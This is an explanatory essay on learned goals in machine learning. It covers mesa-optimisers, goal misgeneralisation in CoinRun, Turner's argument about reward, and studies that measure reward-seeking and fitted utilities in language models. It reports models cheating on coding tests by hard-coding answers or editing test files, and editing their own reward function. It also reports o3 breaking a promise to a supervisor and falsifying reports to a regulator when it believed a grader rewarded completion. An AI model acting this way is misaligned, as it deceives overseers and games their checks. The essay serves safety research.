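Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes being optimised for an objective from optimising for it. Designers have optimised bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap isn't trying to achieve anything. Evolution optimised humans for replication, but humans mostly pursue other goals. Mikulik remarks that gamete donation would be far more popular if people cared about replication itself.

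The main example is a program that learns to get through mazes and receives a reward for reaching the exit door. Every exit door in training is red. The developer then freezes the policy and tests it in mazes where the exit doors are blue and some other objects are red. The program might still go to the doors, it might break down and walk into walls, or it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. Training can't rule out this last result, because going to doors and going to red things required the same actions and earned the same reward in every training maze.

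Mikulik calls the goal that a system pursues its "utility", but acknowledges that this is a loose use of the word. It doesn't imply that the system ranks gambles by their expected utility, so "learned goal" is a safer name.

Mikulik's essay informally introduces a longer paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the training method the base optimiser and the quantity it improves the base objective. Training may produce a model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Programmers write only the base objective, since the mesa-objective arises during training.

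Whether a model has a mesa-objective depends on how it works inside, not on how it behaves. An image classifier has a base objective, such as log loss, but generally has no mesa-objective, because it computes a class without searching for anything. Every system does have what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the goal that a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. A bottle cap's behavioural objective might give 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else, which fits the cap's behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

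They also separate two ways training can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when the base objective doesn't match what the programmers intended, as with the flawed reward models of the previous section. Inner alignment fails when the mesa-objective doesn't match the base objective. A maze program that searched for routes to red objects would fail at inner alignment, even though its reward for reaching the door matched what the programmers intended.

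### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to optimise a different reward.

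An agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, so raw success rates are misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The reward function stayed the same, so the improvement came from the training examples.

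In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, pursuing keys even when extra ones could not earn it more reward.

These agents' exact goal is harder to identify, because running towards the tall wall at the end of a CoinRun level looks much like running to the right. Further tests suggested that the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right, but the part that predicts future reward had learned a different proxy, so the agent may not have had a single learned goal. The behaviour also did not show that the network was searching for ways to move right, as a mesa-optimiser would, because a set of habits could produce the same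 run.

The same ambiguity affects ordinary supervised learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. The labels were correct, but they could also be predicted from the hospital.

### Turner's argument against reward as a goal

The coin agent pursued something other than the coin. Turner (2022) argues more generally, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training on a reward usually won't produce a system that mainly values reward. Turner also argues that a reward function isn't a kind of utility function, because it determines how training changes the policy rather than expressing how good outcomes are. The argument covers model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which don't plan ahead using a model of the world.

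A REINFORCE update strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded output, and the policy does not need to receive the reward as an input. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and steer the robot towards it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually train it to press the button instead of tidying.

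Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. In the red-door mazes, training selected as strongly for reaching red things as for getting reward.

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the program explores enough. Suppose that binning rubbish earns a reward of 1, pressing the button earns 10, and the robot presses the button by accident once in a million attempts. Over 10,000 training attempts, it has about a 1% chance of ever pressing the button. If it never does, no update directly favours pressing, even though pressing would have the highest expected reward.

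By this argument, training on a reward can produce a system that seeks reward, but isn't guaranteed to. Turner accepts that if an agent is already acting on thoughts about reward when it receives the reward, the update will strengthen those thoughts. Turner also expects intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, as people do, but not as their main motive. In the essay, "reward optimizer" means only a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

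### What caring about low loss could mean

Turner applies a similar lesson to losses, and elsewhere separates four senses in which people talk about a loss function:

- the computation that a training program carries out
- the mathematical function, such as −log q(y)
- a loss that supposedly represents a goal, such as writing good novels
- a loss that a model itself wants to keep low

Turner doesn't object to discussing the computation or the mathematical function, but would stop describing losses as representing goals. Calling a loss "aligned" with writing good novels doesn't specify how a model trained on it will think or act. Saying that a model wants low loss can be useful if the speaker explains what the model would be trying to bring about.

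There are several possibilities even for a rain forecaster. Suppose the chance of rain is 80%, but a faulty gauge misses half of all rainy days, so the chance that the recorded label is "rain" is 40%.

| What the forecaster pursues | Forecast that serves this | What else would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the weather | 80% | Better weather data |
| Agreement with the recorded label | 40% | Changing the record |
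| A low number where the computer stores the loss | 40% | Overwriting the number |
| Nothing | Whatever its formula gives | Nothing |

If the same fault affected the training records, log loss would favour a forecast of 40%, because log loss compares forecasts with the labels and not with the weather. A trained forecaster that reports 40% could then belong in any row except the first. We can't tell from its forecasts alone whether it cares about labels, cares about stored numbers, or just has a formula that fits the labels.

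The rainfall model from the first section, which multiplies the depth of cloud by θ, clearly belongs in the last row. It has no representation of the gauge, the record or the loss, and it doesn't compare possible forecasts before giving one. A language model is harder to place because it may have learned a lot about how developers train language models. But its low loss on text isn't evidence that it pursues low loss. Pretraining on fixed text can't directly reinforce steering outcomes or tampering with labels or stored numbers.

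### Replies to Turner

Several replies limit the scope of Turner's argument. One is that the people who design the training still aim for high reward. They choose algorithms and network sizes partly by how much reward the resulting policies earn, so the process as a whole selects for high reward even if no finished policy pursues it. This is compatible with Turner's claim about policies. It also explains why a badly written reward is dangerous even when the model doesn't pursue reward, since training still strengthens the behaviour that earns it.

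Another reply is that Turner's argument doesn't directly apply to systems that use a reward when choosing actions, such as the planners in the previous section. A developer could design such a system to pursue reward.

A policy can also learn to track reward even if the training method is model-free. Suppose a game has two levers, one that pays out on 80% of pulls and one that pays out on 20%. A policy without memory that trains while the left lever is better will learn to pull left, and it will keep pulling left if someone swaps the levers after training.

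Suppose a network has a memory, receives the rewards from its earlier pulls as input, and is trained on many games in which the levers sometimes swap. If there is a 1% chance of a swap just before the current game, the odds of a swap start at 1 to 99. A failure on the left lever is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so each failure in a row multiplies those odds by 4. They reach 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore switches to the right lever after the fourth failure, and training pushes the network towards that rule. Once the network has learned the rule, it can respond to a swap without any further change to its parameters.

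So a policy gradient can produce a policy that uses reward to decide what to do. It is less clear whether such a network counts as a reward optimiser by Turner's definition, because pulling the better lever is also its task, so doing the task and getting the reward never require different actions in this game.

### Turner's reassessment

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often cheat on programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected answers to the tests. In December 2025, Turner told the many people who had asked about this that it didn't show that reward was the target after all. Such a model has found an unintended way to pass the tests, which is different from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake.

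Turner stood by the claims that reward isn't by definition a system's target and that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. Turner still expected that reinforcement learning wouldn't produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal, and cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude edited the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

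That figure concerns tampering with the reward. As Turner acknowledged, there was no experimental evidence on whether models choose ordinary actions because of the reward, since different motives can lead to the same action. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. If a model writes that a step will earn more reward, it may just mean that the step is good, or it may be imitating the way AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want the reward as a means to something else.

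Turner withdrew his 2022 argument that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in reinforcement learning, before the system had a concept of reward. This may be true of a robot trained from scratch. But a language model is pretrained on text about reward and reinforcement learning, so it can reason about reward from the first step of reinforcement learning. If that reasoning helps it succeed, training can strengthen it.

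Turner therefore considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022. Another reason was that pretraining text often portrays clever AI systems as reward-seekers, and a model that regards itself as a clever AI system may behave the same way. Even so, Turner predicted that standard reinforcement learning alone would not produce a reward optimiser. The prediction would be refuted only if a model chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal.

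### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs about the grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a way to test for reward motives. Their definition is broader than Turner's. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a program that marks a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

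*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model, late in its reinforcement learning. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But prompts like this are an unreliable test because a model may suspect a trick. One model sided with users over the grader, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

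Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed by training them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and an OpenAI leadership that wants ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

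grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the shares were 90% and 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model sided with the leadership.

The documents need to include an opposing authority, because in early trials, when they described the wishes of only one authority, models inferred what the others wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and so used comprehensions.

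To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and training may not have fully overcome this.

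### More training, more attention to the grader

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each version, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

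Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities (users, leadership and EU law) grew during training. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The grader's advantage grew clearly on short Python tasks but more weakly and less consistently on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

Later versions might have absorbed the documents better. The stable gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because better recall would strengthen an existing preference for the grader but leave near-zero gaps unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the rise.

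The team also tested honesty, because coding style is harmless. In one task, a model needed a restricted editing tool to finish its work, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership demanded honesty. In the other version, these preferences were swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
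|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty therefore changed its behaviour, while the belief that the grader rewarded completion had little effect on how often it broke its promise. In one case, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, and broke its promise. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

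The team then tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with unit tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than that trick.

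### What the gap cannot distinguish

The gap measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but doesn't show why. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek it only to prevent training from changing its other goals. Both would follow the grader in these experiments, but they could behave very differently if they became sure that no grader could still affect them, since the second model would then have no reason to seek approval. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition covers both cases.

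The results don't refute Turner's prediction either. The models wrote code in the grader's preferred style or finished tasks that they believed it rewarded. Nobody tested whether they would choose a higher reward signal over both the task and the grader's wishes, or whether they would alter the signal. Some models may treat the grader as the authority on what counts as solving a task, which is closer to pursuing success at the task than to pursuing a high score.

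The measure is also relative, so a model that ignores both authorities would have a gap of zero, as would a model that gives them equal weight. A model might also give more weight to an authority the documents don't mention, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

The evidence of a rise comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Each figure also comes from a single round of training on the documents. When the team repeated one round five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most 6 points, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. Variation of that size couldn't explain the late version's 78-point gap in the honesty test.

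Researchers can also look for a representation of the grader inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where it wrote nothing about grading. A model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval. The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is stronger, because suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

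### Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

Researchers can work out what a model seems to value by asking it to choose between many outcomes, rather than testing for one suspected goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position.

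They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula for reward models works in much the same way.

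The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

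Some of the inferred values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Developers are unlikely to have written such a rate into a loss or reward, so if the fitted utility is real, it differs from the training objective. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models have similar utilities because they are pretrained on similar data. Others have since applied the method to narrower subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used it on 144 scenarios, asking about each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times.

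A good fit is limited evidence of a goal, because a utility function can predict the choices of a program that isn't trying to increase it. For example, a program might always pick the longer of two descriptions. If no two have the same length, its choices are complete and contain no cycles, and a utility function that rises with length predicts every one of them. Yet the program isn't trying to make anything longer. The fitted function is what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, and objects without goals, such as bottle caps, have those too.

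The question format also creates some of the order that the method finds. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that two outcomes are incomparable. If it always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the options gives 50%, which looks like indifference even though the answers didn't depend on the outcomes. The answers are also statements about imaginary situations rather than actions with consequences. A language model could give consistent answers because it has learned how a certain kind of person or assistant would answer. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing some nationalities above others when asked directly. Its direct answers and its pairwise choices then point to different values, and the fit can't show which would guide its actions.

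The results on gambles and open questions partly answer these objections, because there is no reason to expect the program that picks longer descriptions to account for probabilities. But they still only compare one set of answers with another. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. A successful probe shows that the network contains this information, but the network may not use it to choose. To show that a fitted utility is a mesa-objective, researchers would have to show that the model uses it to compare options. One test would be to alter the internal representation of an outcome's utility and see whether the model's plans changed to match.
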